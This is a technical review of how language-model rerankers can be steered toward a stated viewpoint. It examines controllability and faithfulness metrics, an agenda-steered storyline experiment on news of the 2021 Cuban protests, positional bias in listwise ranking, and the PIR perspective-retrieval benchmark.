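# Steering a language model's document ranking toward a chosen perspective: controllability and faithfulness

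## What steering a ranking means and what counts as grounded

Steering a document ranking means rewording the request to change which documents a search system places first, while the documents and the model stay fixed. A topic query such as "effects of the policy" specifies only a subject, so an article praising the policy matches it as well as one attacking it. The request "find coverage showing that the policy failed" also specifies a viewpoint, so an article entirely about the policy is still a wrong result if its evidence points to success.

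*Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (Keith-Norambuena, Rojas-Córdova and colleagues, 2026) uses *agenda* to mean a sentence in ordinary language that describes the perspective the user wants the selected documents to advance. *Controllability* is how reliably the ranking moves in the requested direction when the agenda changes. One ranking that fits the agenda can't establish controllability, because a user who asks for evidence of failure and gets ten critical articles may be searching a collection full of critical articles. A better test is to ask for evidence of success next and see whether different articles come up.

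There are reasons to doubt that ranking models will follow instructions. *FOLLOWIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a query from an instruction that defines which documents count as relevant. For example, one query asks how the Channel Tunnel affected the British economy and way of life, and its instruction rules out articles about the tunnel's cost and construction schedule. Most retrieval models of the time treated words from such instructions as extra search terms. This makes the results worse when the instruction excludes a topic, because the words "construction schedule" then bring up the articles that the user wanted to avoid. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) still describes most ranking models in much the same way, as models that were trained to judge whether a document is on topic and that treat an added condition much like a few more words.

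### From search to ranking to text

A typical system works in two or three stages. A fast search goes through the whole collection and returns a short list. A *reranker*, which is a slower and more capable model, then reorders that list. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025), the rerankers reordered the 100 documents that the search returned for each query. Some systems then show the user the reordered documents. Others have a language model write an answer from the top few, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

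Steering can only affect the ranking of documents on the short list. If the initial search misses an audit of the policy's cost overruns, the reranker can't include it, whatever agenda is in its prompt.

Newer systems follow this sequence less strictly. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses its own search terms, decides how many searches to run and repeats them if the results seem inadequate. An agenda can then affect the search terms as well as the final order. That probably makes steering stronger, but also harder to measure, because the candidate documents change along with the request.

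### Matching words and matching meanings

Keyword matching scores a document by the words it shares with the request. The usual formula is BM25, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

$$\text{BM25}(d,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IDF}(t_i) \cdot \frac{f(t_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t_i,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the words of the request $q$, $f(t_i,d)$ is the number of times a word occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents, so "suppression" counts for more than "government". The constant $k_1$ (usually 1.2 to 2.0) limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$ (0.75) limits the advantage of longer documents. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of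 average length, one occurrence adds the word's IDF weight to the score, two occurrences add 1.375 times that weight, and further repetition never brings the total above 2.2 times that weight.

Suppose the agenda is "violent suppression" and two made-up news items are "Officers arrested forty marchers overnight and held them without charge" and "The minister denied any violent suppression of the marches." The report of arrests contains neither word of the agenda, so $f$ is zero for both words and the report's score is exactly zero. The denial contains both words, so keyword matching ranks it above the evidence.

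An *embedding retriever* turns the request and every document into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the request's. Training moves the vectors of texts with similar meanings closer together, so the arrests can be near "violent suppression" even if they share no words. In a two-dimensional example (real vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more), the agenda could be at (0.8, 0.6), the arrests at (0.6, 0.8) and a football result at (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between two vectors, a common measure of closeness, is then 0.96 between the agenda and the arrests and 0 between the agenda and the football result.

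This solves the problem of missing words but may not solve the problem of viewpoint. The minister's denial covers the same subject in the same words as the agenda, so its vector may well be closer to the agenda's than the vector of the document about the arrests. Weller and colleagues point out that developers have mostly trained neural retrieval models to estimate how similar two pieces of text are. Similarity alone does not separate an article that argues for a claim from one that argues against it. A language model used as a reranker processes the agenda and the document together. The main reason to use one is that it can, at least in principle, treat arrests as evidence of suppression and a denial as evidence against it.

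Keyword matching is still useful. It does well on names, product codes and rare terms, runs without a graphics processor, and lets a user see why a document came up. It also improves a great deal when a capable model writes the queries. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) paired BM25 with GPT-5.5 and reached 83.1% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions over about 100,000 documents, beating the released agents that used embedding retrievers. Much of the gain came from tuning the formula's constants and keeping far longer result lists, but a model can also change its search terms when relevant documents use different words. If "violent suppression" returns little, it can try "arrested" or "detained". Similarly, Sen and colleagues found that on 116 questions about long chat histories, plain text search beat embedding search for every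 pairing of model and agent software, as long as the results went straight into the model's context. Both sets of questions have reference answers, so these results are about finding facts and apply to finding viewpoints only by analogy.

### How a language model puts documents in order

In *pointwise* ranking the model receives the request and one document at a time and answers a yes-or-no question, for instance "Does this document advance the agenda?" Abdallah and colleagues give the score as

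$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 + p(\text{Yes}) & \text{if the answer is Yes} \\ 1 - p(\text{No}) & \text{if the answer is No} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Every "yes" document lands above every "no" document, and the model's confidence settles the order within each group. A hundred documents take a hundred calls. The weak spot is calibration, because the model never compares two documents and a score of 1.8 has to mean the same thing for each of them.

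In *pairwise* ranking, the model receives two documents and picks the one that better meets the request. A document's score is the number of comparisons it wins plus half a point for each tie. Comparing every pair among a hundred documents takes 4,950 comparisons, though sorting methods need far fewer. The choices can also be inconsistent, as when a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In *listwise* ranking, the model receives a numbered list and outputs the numbers in a new order. Under a standard prompt, which *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) reproduces, the model must list all the passages in descending order of relevance, in a form like "4 > 2". Long lists don't fit in the model's input, so the system slides a window along them. With windows of twenty documents that overlap by ten, a hundred documents take nine calls. The output sometimes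 omits a document.

Keith-Norambuena and colleagues use a listwise prompt in their experiment on news of the 2021 Cuban protests. It differs from the standard prompt mainly in that the model must order articles by "how well they advance the agenda" (while also leading towards a fixed final article) instead of by relevance. This kind of steering needs no new training because the whole instruction is in the prompt. According to Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, the drawback is that a model producing one ordering has to weigh topic and conditions together, with no explicit step for rejecting a document that fails a condition. A long, neutral article about the policy could easily outrank a short one with evidence of failure.

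Listwise output also depends heavily on the input order of the documents, more than pairwise output does and much more than pointwise output does. If two runs differ in both agenda and input order, the order may cause some of the change in ranking. A careful test of controllability therefore keeps the input order fixed, or averages the rankings over several shuffles, before applying a measure of ranking change such as the one Weller and colleagues devised.

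### Three properties behind the word "faithful"

When a model writes a paragraph from the reranker's top documents, whether that paragraph is "faithful" depends on whose definition of the word you use.

"Grounded" can mean that a source supports each claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turn this into a test: a sentence $s$ passes if a reader can affirm "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the source passage. If an audit records that the policy cost 40 million more than planned, then "according to the audit, the policy went over budget" passes. "According to the audit, the policy failed" passes only if the auditors drew that conclusion themselves, and steering toward an agenda about failure encourages this error. The test deliberately does not check whether the audit is right. It also does not show whether the model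 drew the claim from the passage. When Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts in the retrieved passages with false ones, models repeated the original fact from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of decidable cases, depending on the model.

"Grounded" can also mean that the output reports a source as written. A summary that changes "the auditors confirmed" to "the auditors alleged" misreports the audit without inventing a finding. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats altering or suppressing content in the source as a different failure from inventing content.

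Some researchers use *faithfulness* to mean balance. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) have models summarise documents that disagree on a yes-or-no question, then compare the shares of "yes" and "no" documents among those the summary cites with the shares in the whole input. They call a close match *faithfulness*, and check separately whether the citations support the sentences. A summary could therefore get a perfect faithfulness score even if every sentence failed the test of Rashkin and colleagues. It is less confusing to keep *faithfulness* for support and accurate reporting, and to call the match between a selection and its collection *representativeness*.

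A paragraph can cite its sources accurately and still misrepresent the collection they came from. Suppose a collection holds ten articles about the policy, six critical and four in its defence. A user reverses the opening request and asks for coverage showing that the policy worked. The system returns three of the four defending articles, and a model writes a paragraph from them with an accurate citation on every sentence. Each sentence passes the "according to" test, but all three cited articles defend the policy, while most of the collection criticises it. If three articles were drawn at random, the chance that all of them would defend the policy is 1 in 30.

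Balepur and colleagues measure such gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The divergence from the collection's split is $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ for the three defending articles, and would have been about 0.01 for two critical articles and one defending article.

The lopsided selection succeeds as steering, because the user asked for defenders and got them. It becomes a fault when somebody presents the paragraph as a summary of the coverage. Even then, people can disagree about what the right balance is. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) scores news summaries both on keeping the proportions of the input, here six to four, and on giving each side an equal voice. Proportions are also harder to measure when documents overlap. If the six critical articles all repeat one agency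 report, a single sentence can cover them all, so *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes counting the documents that a sentence covers. Even if the system returns all ten articles, their order can influence readers. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) cites experiments in which rearranging the results on a disputed topic shifted readers' opinions.

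### Why selecting and writing need different tests

A ranked list of whole documents cannot contain an invented sentence, so checking its claims against the sources will always succeed. The selection can still mislead. One can test it by changing the agenda and comparing the rankings, comparing the selected documents with the full collection, or requesting a viewpoint that the collection contradicts and seeing whether the result still looks convincing. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues stress that steering only selects from what the data contain, but they also warn that someone could use it to build a misleading story out of real articles.

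Extracted sentences can misrepresent their source even when they are copied word for word. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled purely from pieces of news articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. One summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit of Everest. Most of the problems came from separating text from its context, such as a pronoun from its noun or a "but" from the clause before it, and whole documents avoid them. Another 4.9% of the summaries had no such break but still misled readers, for example through a biased choice of sentences, which can happen with extracts of any length. Of five automatic measures in common use, four had little or no correlation with the human judgements. Each summary came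 from a single article, so the percentages don't transfer to a choice among many articles.

Newly written text needs the tests of selection as well as the checks for support and accurate reporting, because a claim checker is normally given only the documents that the writing model received. For example, a model given the three defending articles might write "Most coverage judges the policy a success." The checker would find support for that sentence in the three articles, even though it is false of the full collection of ten.

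## Steering a storyline through news of the 2021 Cuban protests

The most direct test of steering by agenda uses a task in which the selected documents must form a story. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues give a program an earlier and a later news article about the 2021 Cuban protests, and the program picks about ten articles to go between them. For a given pair, only the agenda changes between runs. But each pick determines which articles the program can pick next, so a small early change can alter the rest of the storyline.

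### Building a storyline without an agenda

The unsteered version of the program comes from German, Keith and North (2025), in *Narrative Trails*. It treats the collection as a network and links one article to a later one if the second follows on well from the first. The strength of a link is its *coherence*:

$$\theta(d_u, d_v) = \sqrt{S(d_u, d_v)\cdot T(d_u, d_v)}$$

$S$ measures how similar the two articles are. It is 1 minus the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees, so vectors 36 degrees apart give 0.8. $T$ measures how similar their topics are. The program groups the collection into topics and estimates the probability that each article belongs to each topic. $T$ is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two articles' sets of probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if the articles have no topics in common. With a divergence of 0.25,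 $T$ is 0.75 and the coherence of this pair is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 0.77$.

Multiplying the two numbers gives a link high coherence only when both are high. If $S$ is 0.9 and $T$ is 0.1, the coherence is 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

The formula varies between papers. *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026) uses the square root of the divergence, which would lower the coherence in the example from 0.77 to 0.63. The Cuban experiment measures angles on a two-dimensional map of the articles, while German and colleagues used the full vectors. Angles on the map depend on where its origin is. Articles at (1, 1) and (9, 9) lie in the same direction from the origin, so $S$ would be 1 even though they are far apart. All the methods in the experiment use the same network, so this does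 not favour any of them, but it does make a high coherence score weaker evidence that two articles are related.

The program then removes the weak links. It sets the cutoff as high as it can without splitting the collection into disconnected parts, ignoring dates for this step. Next, it looks for a path between the two end points, choosing the one whose weakest link is strongest. For example, it prefers a path with three links of 0.65 to one with links of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which has a higher average but contains one jarring jump. It finds this path with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding routes in a network. The algorithm keeps a queue of partial paths and always extends the one whose weakest link is strongest.

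German and colleagues tested their program on 50 pairs of end points from 540 news articles about Covid-19 and the Cuban protests. The weakest link in its paths averaged 0.69, compared with 0.50 for an earlier method called Narrative Maps and 0.34 for random articles. This is unsurprising because the program maximises the weakest link. It always returns the same path for a given pair, which is a drawback for a reader with a question in mind.

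### Letting a model choose the next article

To add an agenda, Keith-Norambuena and colleagues use a language model at each article in the storyline. The program finds the five possible next articles with the strongest links, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, ranks them. The prompt contains the agenda, the titles chosen so far, the titles of the current and final articles, and the five candidate titles, but no article text. If an article headlined "Calm returns to Havana" described beatings in its third paragraph, the ranking would not take them into account.

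Here is a made-up network of five articles in order of date.

| Article | Title | Links to later articles |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Thousands march across Cuba | B 0.90, C 0.75 |
| B | Havana blames US embargo for unrest | E 0.80 |
| C | Police detain dozens after marches | D 0.85, E 0.65 |
| D | Mothers wait outside prisons for news | E 0.70 |
| E (end) | Washington sanctions Cuban officials | |

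Without an agenda, the program returns A, B, E, whose weakest link is 0.80. The alternatives are A, C, D, E at 0.70 and A, C, E at 0.65.

Now suppose the agenda is "Cuban regime violently suppressing protesters", one of those in the experiment:

1. At A, the candidates are B and C. The model ranks the arrests first, so C goes to the front of the queue and B goes behind it. The program also records the strength of the path to each: 0.75 for C and 0.90 for B.
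2. At C, the candidates are D and E. The model ranks the prisons first. The program records 0.75 for D and 0.65 for E.
3. At D, the only candidate is E. The path through D reaches E with a strength of 0.70, which beats the 0.65 on record, so the program accepts it and returns A, C, D, E.

The unsteered program would have gone from A to B, because 0.90 is more than 0.75. The steered program chooses the next article by the model's rank and uses path strength only to drop a candidate if it has already recorded a stronger path to the same article.

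That filter can undo the steering. If the link from C to E in the example is raised from 0.65 to 0.72, then at D the path to E (0.70) is weaker than the one on record (0.72), so the program drops it and D becomes a dead end. The program then goes back to B, the oldest second choice in its queue, and reaches E from there. It returns A, B, E, the same storyline as with no agenda, although the model ranked the arrests and the prisons first. This follows from the published pseudocode, but the paper doesn't report how often it happens in practice.

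The program can also miss good material because it gives the model only the five most strongly linked candidates at a time. Even the best article for the agenda never reaches the model if its link is the sixth strongest. Similarly, a reranker cannot recover documents that the initial search missed.

### The experiment

The collection has 418 articles, mostly from US news sources, published between December 2020 and late 2021. The authors chose 64 pairs of end points, favouring pairs that were far apart on the map. They wrote six agendas. Two use words that appear in the articles themselves:

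- Freedom Uprising: "Cubans demanding freedom from communist rule"
- Diaspora Solidarity: "Cuban-Americans rallying to support protesters in Cuba"

Two more need some inference, since reporters write about arrests and beatings more often than about "violently suppressing" anyone:

- Regime Crackdown: "Cuban regime violently suppressing protesters"
- Government Censorship: "Cuban government controlling information through internet restrictions"

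The last two contradict the collection and serve as controls.

The authors compared model steering with the unsteered program and with keyword matching. The keyword method uses TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25, and scores each candidate as

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \cdot \text{coherence} + 0.5 \cdot \text{TF-IDF similarity to the agenda}$$

Three methods, six agendas and 64 pairs make 1,152 combinations to evaluate. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1, read the full text of each storyline's articles and rated the storyline from 1 to 10, once for coherence and once for how strongly it argued for the agenda. The second rating is called the *alignment score* and is unrelated to AI alignment. The judges were instructed to give 3 to 5 when the articles were merely on the same subject as the agenda, and 7 or more only when the storyline gave it real argumentative support.

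The two judges agreed closely on alignment, with a correlation of 0.88, and less closely on coherence, with 0.53. The alignment correlation may overstate their agreement. Average scores run from about 2 on the contradicted agendas to nearly 7 on the literal ones, so the judges could correlate well across all the storylines just by agreeing on which agendas suit the collection. The comparison of methods depends on whether they also agreed on which storylines were better for a given agenda, and a correlation within each agenda would have shown this.

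### What steering changed

| Method | Coherence | Alignment, all six agendas | Literal agendas | Agendas needing inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.33 | 4.48 | | |
| Keyword matching | 6.28 | 4.64 | 6.91 | 4.78 |
| Model steering | 6.19 | 4.80 | 6.65 | 5.25 |

The model beat keyword matching by about half a point, or 9.9% (p = 0.017), on agendas that require inference. The gain was largest on Regime Crackdown, at 13.3% (p = 0.037), so the gain on Government Censorship was probably about 6 or 7%. On literal agendas, keyword matching did slightly better and cost less to run.

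In one Crackdown storyline, the model added articles about arrests, police deployment and mass trials, even though none of them contain the phrase "regime crackdown". The storyline also includes articles about American politicians reacting to the crackdown. The explanation given in the paper is that the collection has far more reporting from the United States than from Cuba. A user who wanted evidence of suppression would also get a fair amount of commentary on it.

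Steering reduced coherence by only 0.14 points, or 2.2%. The design probably explains much of why the drop was so small. Every link in the network has already passed the cutoff, and the model only chooses among the five strongest links from each article, so even a poor choice leads to a fairly coherent next step. There also seem to be many good routes through a collection like this one. In Keith-Norambuena's tests, changing how the formula combines $S$ and $T$ produced different storylines that language-model judges rated about equally good.

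To show that steering changes the selection, the paper compares steered and unsteered paths for a representative pair of end points. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of articles in both paths divided by the number in either, ranges from 0.25 to 0.50. For two paths of about 11 or 12 articles, that means sharing roughly five to eight, including the two fixed end points, so about half the storyline changes. The paper doesn't report the overlap between two runs with the same agenda. The model runs at a temperature of 0.3, which adds some randomness to its output, so even identical requests could give somewhat different paths.

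### Whether the model beat no steering at all

The paper's table reports the unsteered score of 4.48 only as an average over all six agendas. Readers therefore can't compare the model's steered score of 6.65 on literal agendas with an unsteered score on those same agendas.

The paper's scatter plot shows each change in alignment relative to no steering, and four labels on it give changes of −1.8%, −5.2%, +15.2% and +5.2%. The labels don't name a method or agenda, but they look like averages for each method on each type of agenda. Both methods have the same unsteered baseline, and combining the labels with the averages in the table gives nearly matching baselines for each type. On literal agendas, the model's 6.65 at −5.2% implies a baseline of 7.01, and keyword matching's 6.91 at −1.8% implies 7.04. On agendas needing inference, 5.25 at +15.2% implies 4.56, and 4.78 at +5.2% implies 4.54.

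The four labels could instead be the model's results on the four agendas in the plot's legend, which lists Freedom, Diaspora, Crackdown and Censorship in that order. The model would then have lost 1.8% on Freedom Uprising and 5.2% on Diaspora Solidarity.

Both readings are inferences, but on both, model steering seems to have produced storylines that argued for literal agendas slightly less well than unsteered storylines did. The paper compares the model with keyword matching on these agendas but doesn't discuss this possible shortfall.

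The 0.36-point loss may be noise. The effect size reported for Regime Crackdown implies that scores vary by about 1.7 points from storyline to storyline, so with 128 storylines per method, the loss is less than two standard errors. It could also be real. A collection about people protesting against a communist government already supports "Cubans demanding freedom from communist rule", and an unsteered storyline through it scores about 7 out of 10. Steering can therefore add little, and a model choosing by title could easily replace a strong article with a weaker one that has a catchier headline.

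On agendas that require inference, steering with the model improved results by roughly 10 to 15% over no steering, depending on how the result is interpreted. This is the better evidence for steering because it compares the same request with and without the model.

### How far to trust the comparison

Keyword matching was a weak baseline because half of its score is coherence, whereas the model's ranking doesn't have to account for coherence once the program has chosen the five candidates. Suppose one candidate has a coherence of 0.80 and a TF-IDF similarity to the agenda of 0.05, and another has 0.65 and 0.15. The second is three times as similar to the agenda but scores lower, 0.40 to 0.425. Part of the model's lead could therefore come from ranking without this constraint, rather than from interpreting the agenda better. A fairer baseline would rank the same five candidates by keywords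 alone.

The experiment doesn't compare Gemma with an embedding retriever, which would have been an even more informative baseline. An embedding retriever could also connect arrests with "violent suppression", and the program has already computed embeddings for every article. If ranking the five candidates by their embedding similarity to the agenda worked as well as Gemma, there would be little reason to use a language model here.

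The model's task was harder in one respect, because it worked from titles while the judges read whole articles. The paper describes the keyword method as comparing the agenda with the candidate "documents", which suggests that this method used the full text.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the p-values alone indicate. The paper mentions no correction for testing several hypotheses. With one test for each of the three types of agenda, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests) would require a p-value below 0.0167, and the main result is about at that threshold, at 0.017. The result for Regime Crackdown, at 0.037, would fail even with two tests, where the threshold is 0.025. The storylines also aren't independent of each other, because 64 storylines of about 12 articles need some 750 articles and the collection has only 418, so many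 articles must appear in more than one storyline. On the other hand, the reported figures for Crackdown (t = 2.11, d = 0.37) are consistent with a test that treats the two methods' storylines as unrelated groups. Both methods ran on the same 64 pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison was possible and might have given a clearer result.

No people rated the storylines, though a human evaluation is planned. The paper acknowledges that two language models can agree and still share a bias. This risk is greater here because a language model also did the steering. If Gemma, Claude and GPT classify articles similarly as supporting "violent suppression", the judges will rate Gemma's choices higher than those of a word-counting formula, even if a human analyst would not.

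These results come from one collection about one event, with only two agendas of each type. That is too few to show that the model was useful because some agendas required inference. Regime Crackdown and Government Censorship differ from Freedom Uprising and Diaspora Solidarity in more ways than vocabulary. For instance, the collection may have fewer articles about censorship.

### Prompts that reason, and vague agendas

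Rewriting the prompt had the largest effect in the paper. The new prompt, used on the 17 pairs that were farthest apart, instructed the model to consider before ranking whether each candidate supports the perspective, contradicts it or does neither, and whether it helps to reach the final article. Alignment rose from 4.04 to 5.07 (p = 0.017), and coherence stayed at 6.15. Each storyline took 161 seconds instead of 32.

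The authors point out a confound, which is that the new prompt also defines what it means for an article to "fit" the perspective. The article has to provide evidence, examples or context that reinforces the perspective, and an article that contradicts or undermines it doesn't fit. The original prompt only asks how well each article advances the agenda. The definition alone might account for much of the gain while adding almost no time, and a run with the definition but no reasoning would settle whether it does. The gain of about one point is more than three times the 0.32-point difference between model steering and no steering in the main experiment, although the two come from different sets of pairs. Either way, the wording of the instruction seems to matter a great deal.

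The two prompts also led to different articles, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58 between their paths for the same agenda. The similarity between steered and unsteered paths was 0.25 to 0.50. Rewriting the prompt while keeping the same agenda therefore changed the paths almost as much as adding an agenda did, so path overlap alone is a poor measure of controllability.

Varying the number of candidates from 1 to 10, the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, or the model size from 270 million to 12 billion parameters made no statistically significant difference on the small samples used. The largest model was the one from the main experiment, so the results provide little evidence about what today's much stronger models would do with the same titles.

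In the same exploratory runs, vague agendas scored higher than specific ones. The authors suggest that too much detail makes it harder for the model to recognise relevant articles. If the judges scored each storyline against the wording used to steer it, another possible explanation is that vague claims are easier to support. Almost any article about the protests is some evidence that "the government mistreats its people", while few are evidence that "police in Havana beat detained protesters in July". Steering with both wordings and having the judges score all the storylines against the specific one could separate the two explanations.

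### The order of the candidates

As in other listwise ranking, the order of the five titles may affect the model's choice. In the pseudocode, the program sorts the candidates by link strength before passing them to the model, so the most coherent one probably comes first. If Gemma tends to favour the top of a list, its choices will shift towards the most coherent article whatever the agenda is. That would weaken the steering and help explain why coherence fell so little. The paper doesn't report shuffling the candidates.

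Several papers from 2026 measure the size of such order effects, which are smaller for short lists. The closest to this setting is *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which tests Gemma 4 12B, a newer model of the same size. The model had to choose the right label for a text, such as what a bank customer wants. On banking messages, changing the order of the options changed the model's choice in 2.7% of cases with two options and in 7.7% with 20. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 3.7% and 14.3%.

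If reordering five titles changed the top choice 5% of the time, a storyline of ten independent choices would have a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of at least one change. After the first change, the model would be choosing from different lists. The true rate could well be higher for agendas than for bank messages, which usually have one correct label. In *Consider, Then Choose*, the choice changed most often where the model was unsure when it judged the options one at a time, and several articles about arrests might all advance the Crackdown agenda about equally well. The model's confidence in its choice from the list predicted these changes poorly.

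Input order affects the ranking more when the list is longer. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters rank 25 films or books for a user, each time in 20 different input orders. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was between 0.58 and 0.70, so two rankings of the same items put 15 to 21% of pairs in opposite orders, on average.

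The direction of the bias isn't consistent, so one can't simply correct for it. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found that rerankers trained on search results did worse when the relevant passage came late in the list. One of the models that Bito and colleagues tested instead put early items in its top five less often than late ones. Training is one possible reason for the difference. Qiao and colleagues note that relevant passages usually come early in the training data for search rerankers, so a model can learn to rely on position.

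Rankings of search results also get worse when the input order is unhelpful. *ResRank* (2026) describes a reranker that lost more than 6 points on average across BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, when its input was reversed. One of the largest drops was on Touché, the BEIR benchmark most relevant to steering by viewpoint because its task is to find arguments on disputed questions. A random shuffle did less damage in the tests by Qiao and colleagues, where two standard rerankers lost 1.3 and 1.8 points.

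Average ranking quality can hide changes in which passages a model selects. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026), models scored 100 passages in groups of 20 and kept those above a cutoff, then repeated the process with the passages shuffled. Five trained scorers ranked almost equally well by the usual measure, but the overlap between the sets that one scorer kept under different orders ranged from 0.66 for the least stable to 0.84 for the most stable. The overlap was 0.44 for an untrained Qwen3-4B and 0.71 for GPT-5.4. These figures use the same Jaccard measure as the Cuban storylines. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results show that overlap can fall well below 1 even when the request stays the same.

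Frohmann and colleagues raised the untrained model's overlap from 0.44 to 0.71 by averaging over ten orders, which took ten times the computation. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) tested whether disagreement between two orders predicts how unstable the ranking will be under four new ones, using two 7-billion-parameter models and lists of 20 recommendations. The correlations were weak, from −0.06 to 0.28, which gives little support for saving computation by trying two orders first and averaging over more only where they disagree. The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the comparison included the original two orders, so a test that reused those orders would have overstated how well disagreement predicts instability.

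In a storyline, the input order can be held fixed only until two agendas lead to different articles, because the candidate lists differ from then on. A cleaner test of controllability would use a single article and have the model rank its five candidates under each agenda, presenting them in every possible order. Five titles have 120 orders, which would take about six minutes per agenda at the original experiment's speed of around three seconds per choice. If switching from Freedom Uprising to Regime Crackdown changed the top choice much more often than shuffling the titles did, one could attribute the difference to the agenda.

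## Asking search systems for supporting or opposing documents

The Cuban storylines had no answer key, so language models had to judge how well each one fitted its agenda. Requests for or against a stated claim are easier to score, because people have already labelled many arguments by the side they take. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used labels like these to build PIR, a benchmark of 7,494 requests over 10,286 documents. Its scores are out of date, since it was released in May 2024 and its retrievers date from 2022 or earlier, but its design and weak points are still useful to study.

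### Pairs of requests that differ in one phrase

Each request in PIR has a *root query*, which gives the subject, and a *perspective*, which specifies the kind of document the user wants. For example, one root query is the claim that schools should allow military recruitment. If the user wants a supporting claim, the correct document argues that young people should hear of the opportunities, and if the user wants an opposing claim, it is one arguing that schoolchildren are too young to target. Every root query has at least two perspectives, and no document is correct for more than one of them.

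The requests come from six existing datasets. The scores in this table are explained below it.

| Dataset | What changes between paired requests | BM25 | DPR | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | supports or opposes a claim | 39.1 | 35.3 | 52.1 |
| Ex-FEVER | claim that a passage supports or refutes | 53.7 | 47.1 | 52.4 |
| AllSides | left-wing or right-wing media | 17.6 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
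| AmbigQA | detail that settles an ambiguous question, such as a US state | 23.8 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| AGNews | same topic elsewhere, or same place with another topic | 9.1 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| StoryAnalogy | analogous story, or one with similar entities | 71.3 | 45.3 | 86.1 |
| Average | | 35.8 | 33.2 | 44.3 |

Only the first three datasets involve taking sides. The others test whether a short phrase can redirect a search at all, so the average is a weaker measure of how systems handle viewpoints than one might expect from the benchmark's name.

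The score is *p-Recall@5*. For each request, the retriever succeeds if the correct document is among its first five results. The formula averages over the perspectives $P_r$ of each root query $r$, and then over all the root queries $R$:

$$p\text{-Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\;\frac{1}{|P_r|}\sum_{p \in P_r} \text{success}(r, p, k)$$

Suppose a retriever finds the supporting document on military recruitment but misses the opposing one. Its score for this claim is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. If it finds both documents for a second claim, its p-Recall over the two claims is 0.75, which the table would show as 75.

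A retriever that returns the same five documents for "supports" and "opposes" scores 1 on p-Recall@5 if both correct documents are among them, even though the requested perspective had no effect on the results. If only the first result counted, the same retriever could score at most 0.5. So p-Recall@5 measures whether the correct document is in the top five, which isn't the same as controllability. Comparing each document's rank under the two requests would measure controllability.

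### Neither keywords nor embeddings win everywhere

DPR is an embedding retriever trained on questions answerable from Wikipedia. It does best on AmbigQA, whose documents come from Wikipedia, and does worse than BM25, a keyword-matching method, on the other five datasets. SimCSE, a general sentence-embedding model with no special training for search, has the best average, though BM25 beats it on AllSides and, narrowly, on Ex-FEVER.

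The version of SimCSE in the table had extra training on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training may help, which makes sense because Perspectrum tests a similar distinction, between supporting and opposing a claim. But the version without it scored 50.0 on Perspectrum, so the training added only about two points.

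Two other retrievers scored so low that I would not conclude much from their results. Contriever averaged 4.9, and TART, which was trained on instructions, averaged 7.8.

On AmbigQA, TART's top five results included the right document 0.8% of the time, close to the 0.6% expected from picking five of the 864 documents at random. Contriever has done much better elsewhere, beating BM25 on all three collections in a later benchmark of disputed questions. A fault in the setup seems more likely than a complete failure to search, so TART's score is poor evidence that training on instructions doesn't help.

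For most datasets, retrievers also found fewer correct documents when the request included a perspective. Part of that drop may come from how success is scored. If a request without a perspective counts as successful when either document is retrieved, it has two chances to succeed instead of one.

### The lean toward supporting documents

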